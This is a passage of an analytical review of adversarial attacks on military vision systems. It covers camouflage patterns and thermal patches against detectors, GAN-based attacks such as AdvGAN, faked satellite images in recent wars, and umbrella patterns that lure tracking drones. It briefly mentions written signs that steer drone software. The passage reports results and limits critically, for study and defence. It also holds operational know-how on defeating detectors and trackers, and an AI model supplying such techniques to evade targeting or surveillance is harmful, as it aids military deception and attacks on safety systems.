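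Lighting had a small effect in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, where success ranged from 11% in the evening to 17% in the morning. Real light affected the patterns on the model car much more. The best pattern left AP at 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light. Another recent pattern left AP at 0.23 in normal light but barely worked in low light, where AP was 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the plain car.

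Woo and Lee added artificial snow, rain and fog while computing their patches, to prepare them for bad weather. They concluded that this did not help, because the detector's scores fell less than with patches computed without weather. But mAP, which reflects the detections themselves, was lower with the weather preparation in all six of their comparisons. mAP is probably the more important measure for hiding a car, and by that measure the preparation helped.

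Even with better printing, a real decal has to work on whatever the camera records, whereas a digital one can be tailored to a single image. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated images, and the segmentation model lost the vehicle in all 24. Their general decal, computed to work on many vehicles from many positions, succeeded in ten. The tailored decals also made the model miss 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 3% for the general one. A pattern that has to work everywhere therefore mostly hides only what it covers.

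### What the failed physical test can establish

The printed decal in Shrestha and colleagues' physical test did not hide a model vehicle in any of the 21 pairs of photographs. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

(1 − p)²¹

which drops below 5% when p exceeds 13.3%. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the test cannot exclude that the decals work as well on real objects as in simulation. The 21 pairs of photographs also came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position probably succeed or fail together. If each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to 35%. At closer range than the simulation covered, one of two usable pairs did succeed, which fits the simulated effect of distance but is far too little for an estimate.

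Physical tests in this field often use small samples. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto 3D-printed models 18 cm long, and reported no AP for vehicles seen from above because there were too few photographs to calculate it reliably. Woo and Lee have thousands of frames, but at 25 frames per second these amount to about five minutes of video of three cars. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent photographs would.

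### When the model is unknown

Camouflage patterns work best when the attacker knows the detector. Lou and colleagues computed their pattern against YOLOv3 and cut its average precision (AP) by 96% in digital tests. The same pattern lowered AP from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP, two larger and more recent models, so both would still have found most of the cars.

How well a pattern will work on models it wasn't computed against is as hard to predict as it was for Szegedy and colleagues' handwritten digits. The clothing that Yan and colleagues computed against Faster R-CNN hid people from other detectors in 40% to 96% of digital images, including 66% for YOLOv8. A pattern they computed against YOLOv8 worked in 79% of images on one other model and 14% on YOLOv9. The Voronoi pattern, computed against one version of YOLOv10, lowered AP by 0.51 on a smaller version and by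 0.18 on a large YOLOv9.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (November 2026) found smaller effects on boats, even when the attacker knew the model. A printable pattern on the hull made two YOLO detectors miss 18% and 23% of the boats they had previously found. A different type of model, which the attacker had not used, missed 5% to 8%. Each rate is based on only 33 to 37 images, so the differences are uncertain. The pattern never made a detector give the boat a harmless label. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, about as much as the pattern did.

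### Deceiving the detector without alerting a person

Camouflage that blends a vehicle into its surroundings can hide it from both people and detectors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* cites a 2025 study by Van der Burg and colleagues, who found that standard detectors such as YOLO can stand in for human observers when judging ordinary camouflage. The two disagreed mainly at close range, where high contrast and shape-breaking elements had a strong influence. Computed patterns often rely on strong contrast, so detectors and human observers can judge them differently.

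Woo and Lee measured how smoothing a pattern affects its performance against a detector. Their computation penalises abrupt changes of colour. With a light penalty, strips around the car lowered the detector's score by 81%. With the heaviest penalty, which left an almost uniform colour, the reduction was 47%. With no penalty, it was only 33%, so a pattern doesn't need to look like random noise. It does seem to need some bold shapes, which a person would notice.

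A pattern can lose more of its effectiveness when it has to look like something ordinary. Shrestha and colleagues compared a 1.2 m decal with unrestricted pixels to one that had to use printable colours, avoid fine detail and stay close to an ordinary cargo design. The attack's success rate against one segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. Both rates are low because the decal was small, and the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from the cargo design and how much from the other restrictions.

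The camouflage clothing is meant to solve this problem. Yan and colleagues added a term to their computation that rewards military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. This term raised a measure of colour similarity to the surroundings from 64% to 75%. They did not report how well the clothing misled detectors without it, so it is unknown how much the better colours weaken that effect. They also write that their method reduces human detection rates, but describe no test in which people looked for the wearer. The Fraunhofer researchers did not test their pattern on people either. They maintain that people cannot distinguish the computed Voronoi pattern from an ordinary one. That is plausible, but a soldier in ordinary splinter camouflage can still be easy to see, so the similarity would only keep an observer from suspecting that the pattern does anything unusual.

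A conspicuous pattern is riskiest when a person watches the live video, as a Hornet operator does, and much less risky when people see only the software's reports, as in RAND's scenario. Neither RAND nor the 2026 studies compared such patterns with camouflage nets, which can work against both human viewers and software.

### Patterns of heat

Printed colours may have no effect on a thermal camera, which records the heat radiation that reaches it. For an opaque surface, this radiation is roughly

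R = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface and Tₛ that of the surroundings it reflects, both in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, describes how well the material radiates. The first term is heat that the surface emits, the second heat that it reflects. Two materials at the same temperature can therefore look different. If the surroundings are colder than the surface, the material with lower emissivity looks colder.

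Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, used this effect to hide people. Most of the team works at a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology. They computed a pattern of 48 squares, each with high or low emissivity, to be worn on the upper body. In digital tests, the YOLOv5 detector missed 81% of people with this pattern and 5% of those with a random one. In the physical test, it missed 1.3% of people wearing no pattern at 2–8 m. It missed people wearing the pattern 94% of the time indoors, 82% in front of vegetation and 53% in front of buildings.

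The team attributes the differences to the background. Buildings have many straight edges and leaves have a fine texture, so the detector responds to different features in each place. Patterns computed for one kind of background worked better there than elsewhere. The vegetation pattern succeeded in 91% of cases in the field and 31% in the city. The building pattern succeeded in 80% of cases in the city and 69% in the field.

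Chen and colleagues therefore built a panel of 24 elements whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so that the wearer could switch patterns. With the right pattern, it succeeded in 82% of cases in the field and 56% in the city. The wrong pattern lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points in both. The panel was less effective than the fixed patterns made for each place, but its success rate fell less when the pattern did not match the background.

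The strength of such a pattern also depends on the temperature of the surroundings. The panel changes its emissivity by 0.32. For a panel at 30°C in surroundings at 20°C, the formula gives an apparent difference of about 3°C between its elements, close to the 2–3°C that the team measured. The difference shrinks to about 0.6°C if the surroundings are at 28°C, and disappears if they are as warm as the panel. The pattern should therefore weaken on a hot day, although a person is also harder to see in infrared then.

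In the team's digital tests, very dark squares made the detector miss 82% of people, while squares in a grey close to that of the background made it miss only 35%. But a person watching the thermal video might well notice black squares on somebody's chest, so hiding from the detector can conflict with hiding from human observers in infrared too. The rates were also measured at short distances and, in the physical test, against a known detector. In digital tests, YOLOv8 missed only 24% of the people with the same pattern. Thermal cameras also usually record fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so fine patterns blur sooner with distance.

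### One surface for both cameras

A material's colour is largely independent of its infrared emissivity. Two materials can look alike to the eye but very different to a thermal camera, so one surface could carry one visible pattern and a different infrared one. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) designed such patches for vehicles and tested them in simulation. The patches covered up to 30% of the rectangle around the target.

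On pairs of visible and infrared images taken from drones, the patches succeeded against 64% to 82% of vehicles, depending on the detector, while random patches succeeded against 2% to 11%. The success rate was 36% to 63% against detectors other than the one used to compute the patches, and 54% to 59% in simulated snow, desert and city scenes at night. The same surface can thus fool both cameras in principle, but the colour and heat patterns have yet to survive printing, weather and distance together.

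Huang and colleagues argue that a change in air temperature makes the infrared pattern brighter or darker but preserves its contrast. Their model includes only emitted heat, on the grounds that it dominates when a vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. When the vehicle and its surroundings are close in temperature, reflected heat cancels most of the contrast, as it does for the switchable panel. A parked truck that has cooled overnight may lose that contrast for hours, while one with a running engine would keep more of it. But the engine also heats some parts of the truck more than others, adding a second, unplanned pattern.

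A patch that often fools each camera may fool both at once less often. In a separate test, the patch made YOLOv5 fail in 64% of visible images and 77% of infrared ones. If the failures were independent, both cameras would miss the same vehicle 49% of the time. A drone that counted a detection by either camera would then still find about half of the vehicles.

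## Generative networks that make deceptive patterns and false images

An attacker can compute a camouflage pattern by repeatedly adjusting one design until a detector's score falls, or can train a generative network, a program that learns from example pictures to produce new ones. Researchers have used such networks to make classifiers err, to design patches that look like ordinary pictures, and to fake satellite photographs. Most early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of networks trained against each other. Newer image generators are much easier to use, and they produced the fake satellite images that fact-checkers have traced in recent wars.

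### Two networks trained against each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and compared its two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into a picture, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a picture and estimates the probability that it is a real training example and not a product of the generator. Both networks learn from one objective:

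min_G max_D  E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The first average, E, runs over real pictures x, and the second over random lists z. The sum is high when the discriminator gives real pictures probabilities near 1 and generated ones probabilities near 0. Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it. With photographs of trucks as the real pictures, one round of training goes as follows:

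1. The software takes a batch of truck photographs and has the generator make a batch of fakes.
2. It changes the discriminator's weights slightly, so that the photographs get higher probabilities and the fakes get lower ones.
3. It has the generator make new fakes, works out how each pixel would have to change for the discriminator to rate them higher, and adjusts the generator's weights accordingly.

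Suppose that early in training the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every fake 0.1. The sum is then log 0.9 + log 0.9 = −0.21. If the fakes become so good that the discriminator can only guess, it gives everything 0.5, and the sum falls to log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator cannot push the sum any lower against the best possible discriminator. For a fixed generator, that discriminator is

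D*(x) = p_data(x) / ( p_data(x) + p_g(x) )

where p_data(x) describes how common a picture is among the real ones and p_g(x) how common it is among the generated ones. If a certain kind of picture is three times as common among the real ones, the best estimate is 0.75. It equals 0.5 for every picture only if the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it doesn't guarantee that a real GAN will get there.

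Training can also stall at first because the fakes are poor, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the second term hardly changes when the generator improves a little. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. For a fake that the discriminator rates at 0.01, this gives a gradient in the same direction but 99 times as large. If the generator trains for too long without updates to the discriminator, it may also turn many different random lists into the same picture. Someone who wanted a hundred different fake airfields would then get only a few, each repeated many times.

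*Generative Adversarial Nets* tested the method on handwritten digits, faces and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the objective as a zero-sum game, in which one network's gain is the other's loss.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The "adversarial" in a GAN's name refers to the contest between generator and discriminator (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023), while in "adversarial example" it refers to an attacker who wants a model to err. The two meanings are probably easier to confuse because Ian Goodfellow was the first author of both the 2014 paper that introduced GANs and the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, which generates adversarial examples.

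A GAN trained on photographs of tanks produces pictures of tanks that do not exist. If a weapon's classifier labels such a picture "tank", the label is correct, as it would be for a photograph of a good inflatable tank. The GAN's objective does not include the weapon's classifier, so the generator learns to mislead only the discriminator, which is not needed after training. A generated picture might still confuse a classifier, for instance because it differs slightly from any real photograph, but the GAN was not trained to produce that effect.

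An attacker can make adversarial examples without a generator, for example with the fast gradient sign method. To make them with a GAN, the attacker has to add the target classifier to the training objective.

### A generator trained against a classifier

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, did this with a method they called AdvGAN. Their generator starts from an existing picture x instead of random numbers and outputs a change for every pixel, G(x). The altered picture x + G(x) goes to the discriminator and also to the target classifier f. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

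L = L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge

with

L_adv = E[ ℓ_f( x + G(x), t ) ]

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c) ]

L_adv falls as the classifier's confidence in a false label t, chosen by the attacker, rises. ℓ_f measures how far the classifier's output is from t. L_GAN falls as the altered pictures become harder to distinguish from real ones. L_hinge keeps the change small by adding to the loss any part of its overall size, ‖G(x)‖, above a limit c. The weights α and β set how much realism and smallness count relative to misleading the classifier.

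On handwritten digits, the method succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator, so most of the effect came from attacking the classifier directly. On CIFAR-10, it fooled one large network 99.3% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, a classifier for ordinary photographs, with 100 pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. They limited the change to 0.01 per pixel, half the limit in the truck example. The classifier gave every altered picture the randomly chosen false label. They then showed 50 online workers pairs of original and altered pictures and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered picture in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about the rate expected from guessing.

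AdvGAN did much worse against classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers add attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training set. The team computed the changes against the undefended version of each classifier and tried them on the defended one. The changes succeeded in 6% to 19% of cases on digits, far below the 98% on undefended digits, and in 14% to 29% on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN still did better than two older attacks in all but one comparison, but the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cautioned that this advantage might not extend to a broader range of defences.

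The paper's attack won first place in a public contest by making a defended classifier mislabel about 7% of digits. The "92.76% accuracy" reported in the abstract is the share of digits the classifier still labelled correctly, though it is easy to misread as the attack's success rate.

### One pass or a fresh search

The main advantage of a trained generator is speed. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 pictures, not counting the time to train the generator. The fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that searches for the best change to each picture separately took more than three hours. Once the generator is trained, the attacker no longer needs the target classifier, whereas the other two methods require it for every new picture.

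A generator could alter live video at 30 frames per second, which allows 33 milliseconds per frame, but running a new search for each frame would take too long. The attacker would need access to the drone's computer or video link to insert the changes, though, and with that access could simply delete the truck from the list of detections.

Speed matters little for a pattern on a real truck, because an army computes the pattern once and can take three hours or three weeks to do it. The army also gains nothing from changes as faint as AdvGAN's, which would not survive printing. For a single known view, a fresh search may even work better, since it can exploit details that a general rule misses. Shrestha and colleagues' decals, for example, worked far better when tailored to a single image.

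### A stand-in for an unknown classifier

An attacker may not have a copy of the target classifier, even while training the generator. For that case, Xiao and colleagues trained a stand-in model to imitate the target's outputs, a procedure called distillation. In the simpler version, which they called static, they sent ordinary pictures to the target, trained the stand-in on the outputs, and then trained the generator against the stand-in. In the dynamic version, they alternated between training the generator and the stand-in. They trained the generator to fool the current stand-in, sent the resulting pictures to the target, and then trained the stand-in on the target's outputs for those pictures as well as the ordinary ones.

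| Target classifier | Pictures | Static success | Dynamic success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Digits | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | Digits | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C, same design as the stand-in | Digits | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static version worked well only when the stand-in happened to have the same design as the target. A stand-in can give the same answers as the target on ordinary pictures but different answers on altered ones, and the attack depends on the altered ones. The dynamic version repeatedly compares the two models on altered pictures and corrects the stand-in where its answers differ from the target's. Xiao and colleagues wrote that their method therefore does not depend on transfer. Whether that is true depends on how transfer is defined, since they still computed the attack on one model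 and used it on another. The corrections did make the attack far more reliable.

Both versions need the target's outputs, and the paper does not give the number of queries. An army would need a captured drone with working software to get these outputs.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

A person who sees a patch of garish shapes on a jacket may become suspicious. In 2021, Hu and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for a patch only among the pictures that an existing GAN can make. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes the idea as replacing the patch P with G(z), so that the attacker adjusts the generator's input and not the pixels. In simplified form, the search looks for

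z* = argmin_z E[ s( x ⊕ G(z) ) ]

*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes a search that starts from random noise, z. The generator turns z into a patch, G(z), and the software places the patch in a photograph, x, to produce x ⊕ G(z). The detector gives this image a score, s, for the person it should find. The software works out how to change z to lower s, and moves on to the next photograph.

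The generator's weights stay fixed, and the search does not need the discriminator, as *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023) notes for a similar attack. The adversarial training that gives the GAN its name ends before the attack begins, and it matters only because it taught the generator to make images that resemble its training photographs, so almost any input z produces something fairly natural. The survey suggests that patterns resembling objects also survive printing and filming better than random ones, which is plausible because they contain larger shapes.

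The best patch a GAN can make cannot beat the best of all possible patches, but no search is sure to find that overall best, and the GAN's much smaller set is easier to search. Doan and colleagues (2021) made flower-like patches with a GAN trained on photographs of flowers. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* reports that these patches succeeded up to three times as often as LaVAN, an older patch attack, on the same pictures. However, their target was a whole-picture classifier, not a detector.

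Searching a GAN's inputs instead of a patch's pixels is most useful to an attacker who can only query the detector. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) describes a search over a GAN's 128 input numbers, about a thousandth of the number of pixel values in the patch. Testing the effect of each number separately would take 129 queries per step for the GAN's inputs and about 128,000 for the pixels. At ten queries a second, that is 13 seconds compared with three and a half hours, and a search needs many steps. *Patch of Invisibility* uses an evolution strategy, which needs fewer queries because it randomly varies all the numbers at once and moves towards variations that lower the detector's score. The resulting patches concealed people from a detector.

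A patch showing an animal looks normal on a shirt, but on an army truck it would be as conspicuous as zebra stripes. An army would need a generator trained on foliage, mud or ordinary camouflage. It might not need a GAN at all, since Fraunhofer's Voronoi pattern offers the same two advantages.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures in small steps, so they can turn pure noise into a picture. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the picture, which makes it faster. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) used one in place of the GAN. It reports patches that looked more natural than those of similar methods, including to human raters, but were only "competitive" as attacks in both digital and physical tests.

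Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, still computed the pixels directly, without a GAN or a diffusion model. Their loss has terms for the detector's confidence, the position of its rectangles, and the step that removes duplicate rectangles. Another term favours medium brightness, some variation and smooth changes of colour, but the patch does not have to resemble anything. The team reports higher success than existing attacks on several detectors. It lists natural-looking GAN patches among the earlier work, and writes that existing methods often struggle with changes in light and viewing angle.

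This criticism applies to all patches. A generator can make a patch more pleasant to look at, but the patch still loses effectiveness outdoors, as others do. Newer image generators have had a more obvious effect on false images of whole scenes, which don't have to be captured by a weapon's camera.

### Turning a map into a satellite photograph

A team led by the geographer Bo Zhao at the University of Washington showed how a GAN can fake a city. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep fake geography*, wanted to test ways of detecting false satellite images. They found none made by a GAN that anyone had published, so they made their own. Their method, CycleGAN, translates between two kinds of picture, in this case map tiles (x) and satellite photographs (y). One generator, G, turns maps into photographs, and another, F, turns photographs into maps. Each has its own discriminator. The loss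 is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + βL_cyc

L_cyc = E[ ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ ] + E[ ‖G(F(y)) − y‖ ]

where D_Y judges photographs, D_X judges maps, and ‖ ‖ adds up the differences between pixels. The two GAN terms reward output that looks like a genuine photograph or a genuine map. On their own, they would let G ignore the map and produce any convincing photograph. The cycle term prevents this. It turns the photograph back into a map and penalises every difference from the original, so G has to keep the streets and buildings where they were.

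The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) describes how a team taught a network what Beijing looks like from above, then gave it a map of Tacoma, Washington. The network produced a false satellite image of Tacoma with tall buildings and long shadows. Another version, based on Seattle, had low houses and greenery. The road network stayed much the same in both.

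According to GeekWire, the collection contained 8,064 images, half of them authentic and half fake. Each is 256 pixels wide and covers a kilometre, so a pixel represents about 4 m. A forger could add or remove a bridge at that resolution. An 8 m truck would be only two pixels long, so these fakes would have been useless for hiding or inventing individual vehicles.

### Detecting the false photographs

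To find the fakes, Zhao and colleagues measured 26 features of each image, such as its colours, the sharpness of its edges and its texture, and trained a classifier on them. Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images* (2021) reports that the classifier caught 94% of the fakes and had an "overall reliability" of 73%. The second figure is probably its precision, the share of flagged images that really were fake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Geo-DefakeHop*, give the original F1 score as 83%. This score combines the precision P with the share of fakes found, R:

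F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With R = 94% and P = 73%, the formula gives 82%. If the classifier had instead labelled 73% of all images correctly, the score would be about 78%.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran the same method again and found 92% of the fakes with a precision of 83%. Half of the images were fake, so the method also flagged about 19% of the authentic ones. An intelligence agency would see a much smaller share of fakes. If it checked 10,000 images of which ten were fake, the method would catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,900 authentic ones.

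Their own detector found every fake in the test with no false alarms. GANs reproduce broad shapes well but fine detail less well, and their filters can leave repeating traces. The detector looks for these flaws by cutting each image into small blocks, measuring variations in brightness at different scales, and combining the results. It has only 800 to 62,000 parameters. The F1 score fell only to 96% when the team added strong noise, and stayed at about 98% with ordinary JPEG compression.

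These results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an enemy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one GAN made all the fakes and that the images covered only three cities. In the tests with noise and compression, the detector had also been trained on images altered in the same way as the test images. Like the classifiers in weapons, the detector is learned and vulnerable to distribution shift. A forger could switch to another generator. A forger with a copy of the detector could also use it to train the generator, as AdvGAN does with its target model.

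### The warning of 2019

Two years before Zhao's study, Todd Myers of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that China was already making such fakes. Myers was automation lead in a technology directorate of the agency, which supplies maps and analyses satellite images for the US Department of Defense. ExecutiveGov's *NGA's Todd Myers* quotes him as saying of China's use of GANs, "they're already doing it right now". He described soldiers who train to cross a bridge, then arrive to find no bridge and "a big surprise". The University of Washington attributes the 2019 warning to the agency's director, but Defense One, whose event Myers spoke at, attributes it to Myers.

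Tucker (2019), in *The Newest AI-Enabled Weapon*, summarised the danger as GANs that trick computers into seeing objects that aren't there. This summary mixes two attacks. In Myers's example, the false photograph does show a bridge, so a detector that reported one would be right about the photograph. An adversarial example would make the detector report a bridge in a photograph that shows only a river. Analysts could catch the adversarial example by looking at the picture, but they would have to compare the false photograph with another source to catch it.

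The Tacoma images later showed that Myers's scenario is technically plausible. The statement about China is harder to assess. Zhao and colleagues cited the warning but said they had no convenient and safe access to existing fakes because the fakes were sensitive.

### False satellite images in the wars of 2025 and 2026

False satellite images spread in later wars, though the known ones were aimed at the public. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, mentions some from the four-day war between India and Pakistan in 2025. The best-documented case comes from the 2026 war in Iran, when the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted two pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction.

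The German broadcaster DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that buildings change shape in the "after" picture and that the debris forms a repeating pattern. Rows of cars stand in the same places in both pictures, although the two were supposedly taken a year apart, before and after an attack. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that SynthID, an invisible watermark in pictures made with Google's AI, confirmed that "all or part" of the picture came from Google's tools. Iran had in fact attacked the base, and authentic satellite images showed damage there.

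AFP also found the watermark in a picture of a bomb crater inside an aircraft outline painted on an Iranian airfield. Islam, writing for the fact-checking site Dismislab, reports that the picture came with a claim that Iran had painted such outlines at more than a hundred bases and kept its real jets underground. The story was believable because Russia had painted outlines of bombers at Engels-2. Here the decoy itself was fabricated, and its audience was social media users.

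Other fakes needed less technology. An account posing as MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, posted a picture of smoke over Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery. DW found that the layout of the tanks was genuine but that all the plumes were at nearly the same stage, which suggests that someone copied one plume several times. Brady Africk, an open-source intelligence analyst, told AFP that some manipulated images looked like imperfect AI products and others like manual edits. DW notes that Russia faked satellite images of the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine as early as 2014, the year GANs were invented.

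*לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (וולמן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that Iran also used AI to hide real damage. Iranian forgers erased craters and burn marks from commercial satellite photographs of bombed air bases and of refineries near Abadan. Hiding damage could be more useful to an army than inventing it, because an attacker who believed the pictures might bomb a ruined runway a second time. However, an air force with its own satellites is unlikely to rely on pictures from social media.

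None of these reports identifies a GAN. The watermark in the radar and crater pictures points to Google's AI tools, and a third fake, of burning oil fields, carried the visible mark of Google's Gemini chatbot. A watermark shows which company's tool was used, but not what kind of network the tool runs on. It also helps detect only fakes made with that company's tools, and the fakes that fact-checkers have exposed are probably the carelessly made ones.

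Faking a satellite image takes less work than it did in 2021. Zhao's team had to collect maps and photographs and train a network. On 30 July 2026, Google Earth added a feature that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. It used the image model Nano Banana 2, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*. Google withdrew the feature a day later. The company said people were sharing generated pictures that appeared to violate its policies, in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

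### How each input could reach a weapon

To mislead a weapon, a deceptive input has to enter somewhere between the scene and the decision to strike. A false satellite photograph on social media, for example, has no effect on a drone whose camera is already pointed at a real road. The attacker needs different access at each point where an input can enter.

| Input | Where it enters | What the attacker needs |
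|---|---|---|
| Painted or printed pattern | The weapon's own camera | Control over the surface of the object, and the model or a similar one |
| Pixel changes from AdvGAN | Between the camera and the classifier | Access to the weapon's computer or video link, and the model or its answers during training |
| False satellite photograph | The images used for planning or training | A way into that supply of images, but no knowledge of the weapon's model |

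A painted pattern is the easiest attack to deliver, because an army always controls the surfaces of its own trucks. It is also the hardest to make effective, because the army cannot choose the light, the distance or the angle. Pixel changes are the hardest to deliver, because they require an intrusion into the weapon, but they work almost perfectly on undefended models.

A forger has to introduce a false photograph before launch. Planners might add a target to a list because of it, or load it into a missile as the reference picture for an image-matching seeker. If the forger had moved the hangars in the picture, the seeker would look for a scene that doesn't exist, even though nobody had tampered with the missile or altered the target. A forger could also poison a classifier by adding false photographs to its training set.

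How hard it is to get false images into an army's supply depends on where the army gets its pictures. American agencies can compare public images with classified ones, according to Defense One. Chen and colleagues objected that checking images against other satellites would take far too long. Both can be true, because an agency can check images of a bridge that an operation depends on even if it can't check every picture it receives. Armies without their own satellites have fewer ways to check images, and they depend on companies that may withhold them. During the war in Iran, several companies limited public access to detailed images to prevent their use for targeting, and DW reports that fabricated pictures helped fill the gap.

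Physical decoys avoid the problem of access. Citing the magazine Wired, וולמן reports that the United States and Israel used them against Iranian analysts before their first large attack on Iran's nuclear and missile sites. They set up inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets at their bases and drove armoured vehicles to secondary destinations, so that satellite pictures would suggest routine training or defensive preparations. The images that reached Iran were authentic, so no watermark check or GAN detector would have flagged them. The account doesn't establish how far the decoys influenced the analysts, who were also hearing public statements from Washington about progress in negotiations.

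No public report describes a GAN-made input that misled a weapon in service. An army might keep such a success secret, and its victim might never notice, so there may be unreported cases. But there is little reason to expect many. A GAN can produce deceptive patterns quickly and make them look natural, but an attacker who is painting a truck doesn't need that speed, and ordinary camouflage already looks natural.

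## Objects and signs that steer autonomous drones

Paint, decoys and false pictures make a machine miss a target or report one that isn't there. If the machine also steers itself, an opponent can try to change its course. In 2025, one research team used a patterned umbrella to draw camera drones towards the person they were following, and another used written signs to make the software of simulated drones choose a crowded roof for an emergency landing or pick out the wrong car.

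### How a drone keeps its distance

Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the two programs that do this. After the user marks the person on a screen, a tracker draws a box in each later frame around the region that best matches the marked image. A control program then turns the drone to keep the box in the centre of the frame, and flies it forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size.

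The size of the box can indicate distance because an object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. As long as the tracker follows the same person, the real height stays the same, so a smaller box means the person has moved away.

With the umbrella, s changes. The person opens it towards the drone, and the tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The box shrinks, so the control program flies the drone forwards until the box is back to its original size. The drone stops at

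d = d₀ × s′ / s

where d₀ is the starting distance and s′ the height of the part that the tracker has locked onto. Suppose the person is 1.7 m tall and that part is 0.5 m tall. A drone that started 12 m away would stop at 3.5 m.

Some of the team's patterns drew the drone in further, because the tracker locked onto an ever smaller part of the pattern as the camera came closer and recorded more detail. The team tested these patterns on trackers whose workings it knew completely. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forwards on foot until the tracker's box returned to its original size. Two patterns of this kind brought the drone to within 0.5 m from all seven starting distances, while four simpler patterns never did. All six brought it within 9 m, the range of a net gun, every time. That result means less, because the drone started 6 to 12 m away, sometimes already within 9 m.

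### Flights with commercial drones

The team then flew three commercial drones whose software it did not know, ten times each. Two of them follow a person from just about 2 m away, so for those two only a crash counted as a success.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
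| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The mechanism is better established, because the DJI controller's screen showed the box shrinking onto part of the umbrella while the drone flew forwards and down. In one demonstration, the team then caught the drone with a net gun. The researchers informed both manufacturers, according to their university (UC Irvine, 2026).

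Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looks like a standing person, so it may act partly as a small decoy. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so hiding the person was not enough. A better control would have been an umbrella printed with a photograph of the person. In digital tests, such photographs scored 36% on the team's combined measure, the simpler computed patterns 34%, and the patterns that draw the drone in closer 54%. Xie and colleagues describe no flight in which a commercial drone faced a printed photograph, so it is unclear how much better the computed pattern works than any image of a smaller person.

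Software that looks for inconsistencies in the tracker's output offered little protection. One published check raised an alarm in 61% of cases against the ordinary patterns, but in only 3% against patterns computed to pass it. Another still raised an alarm in 52% of cases against patterns tailored to it, but also in 66% of cases when the person opened a normal umbrella, so a drone that relied on it would often stop for ordinary umbrellas. heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* attributes the weakness to tracking by optics alone. A laser rangefinder would presumably have exposed the false distance at once.

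Research on redirecting trackers has continued. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound against stabilised cameras to make the tracker switch to a different target.

### Text in a picture as part of the prompt

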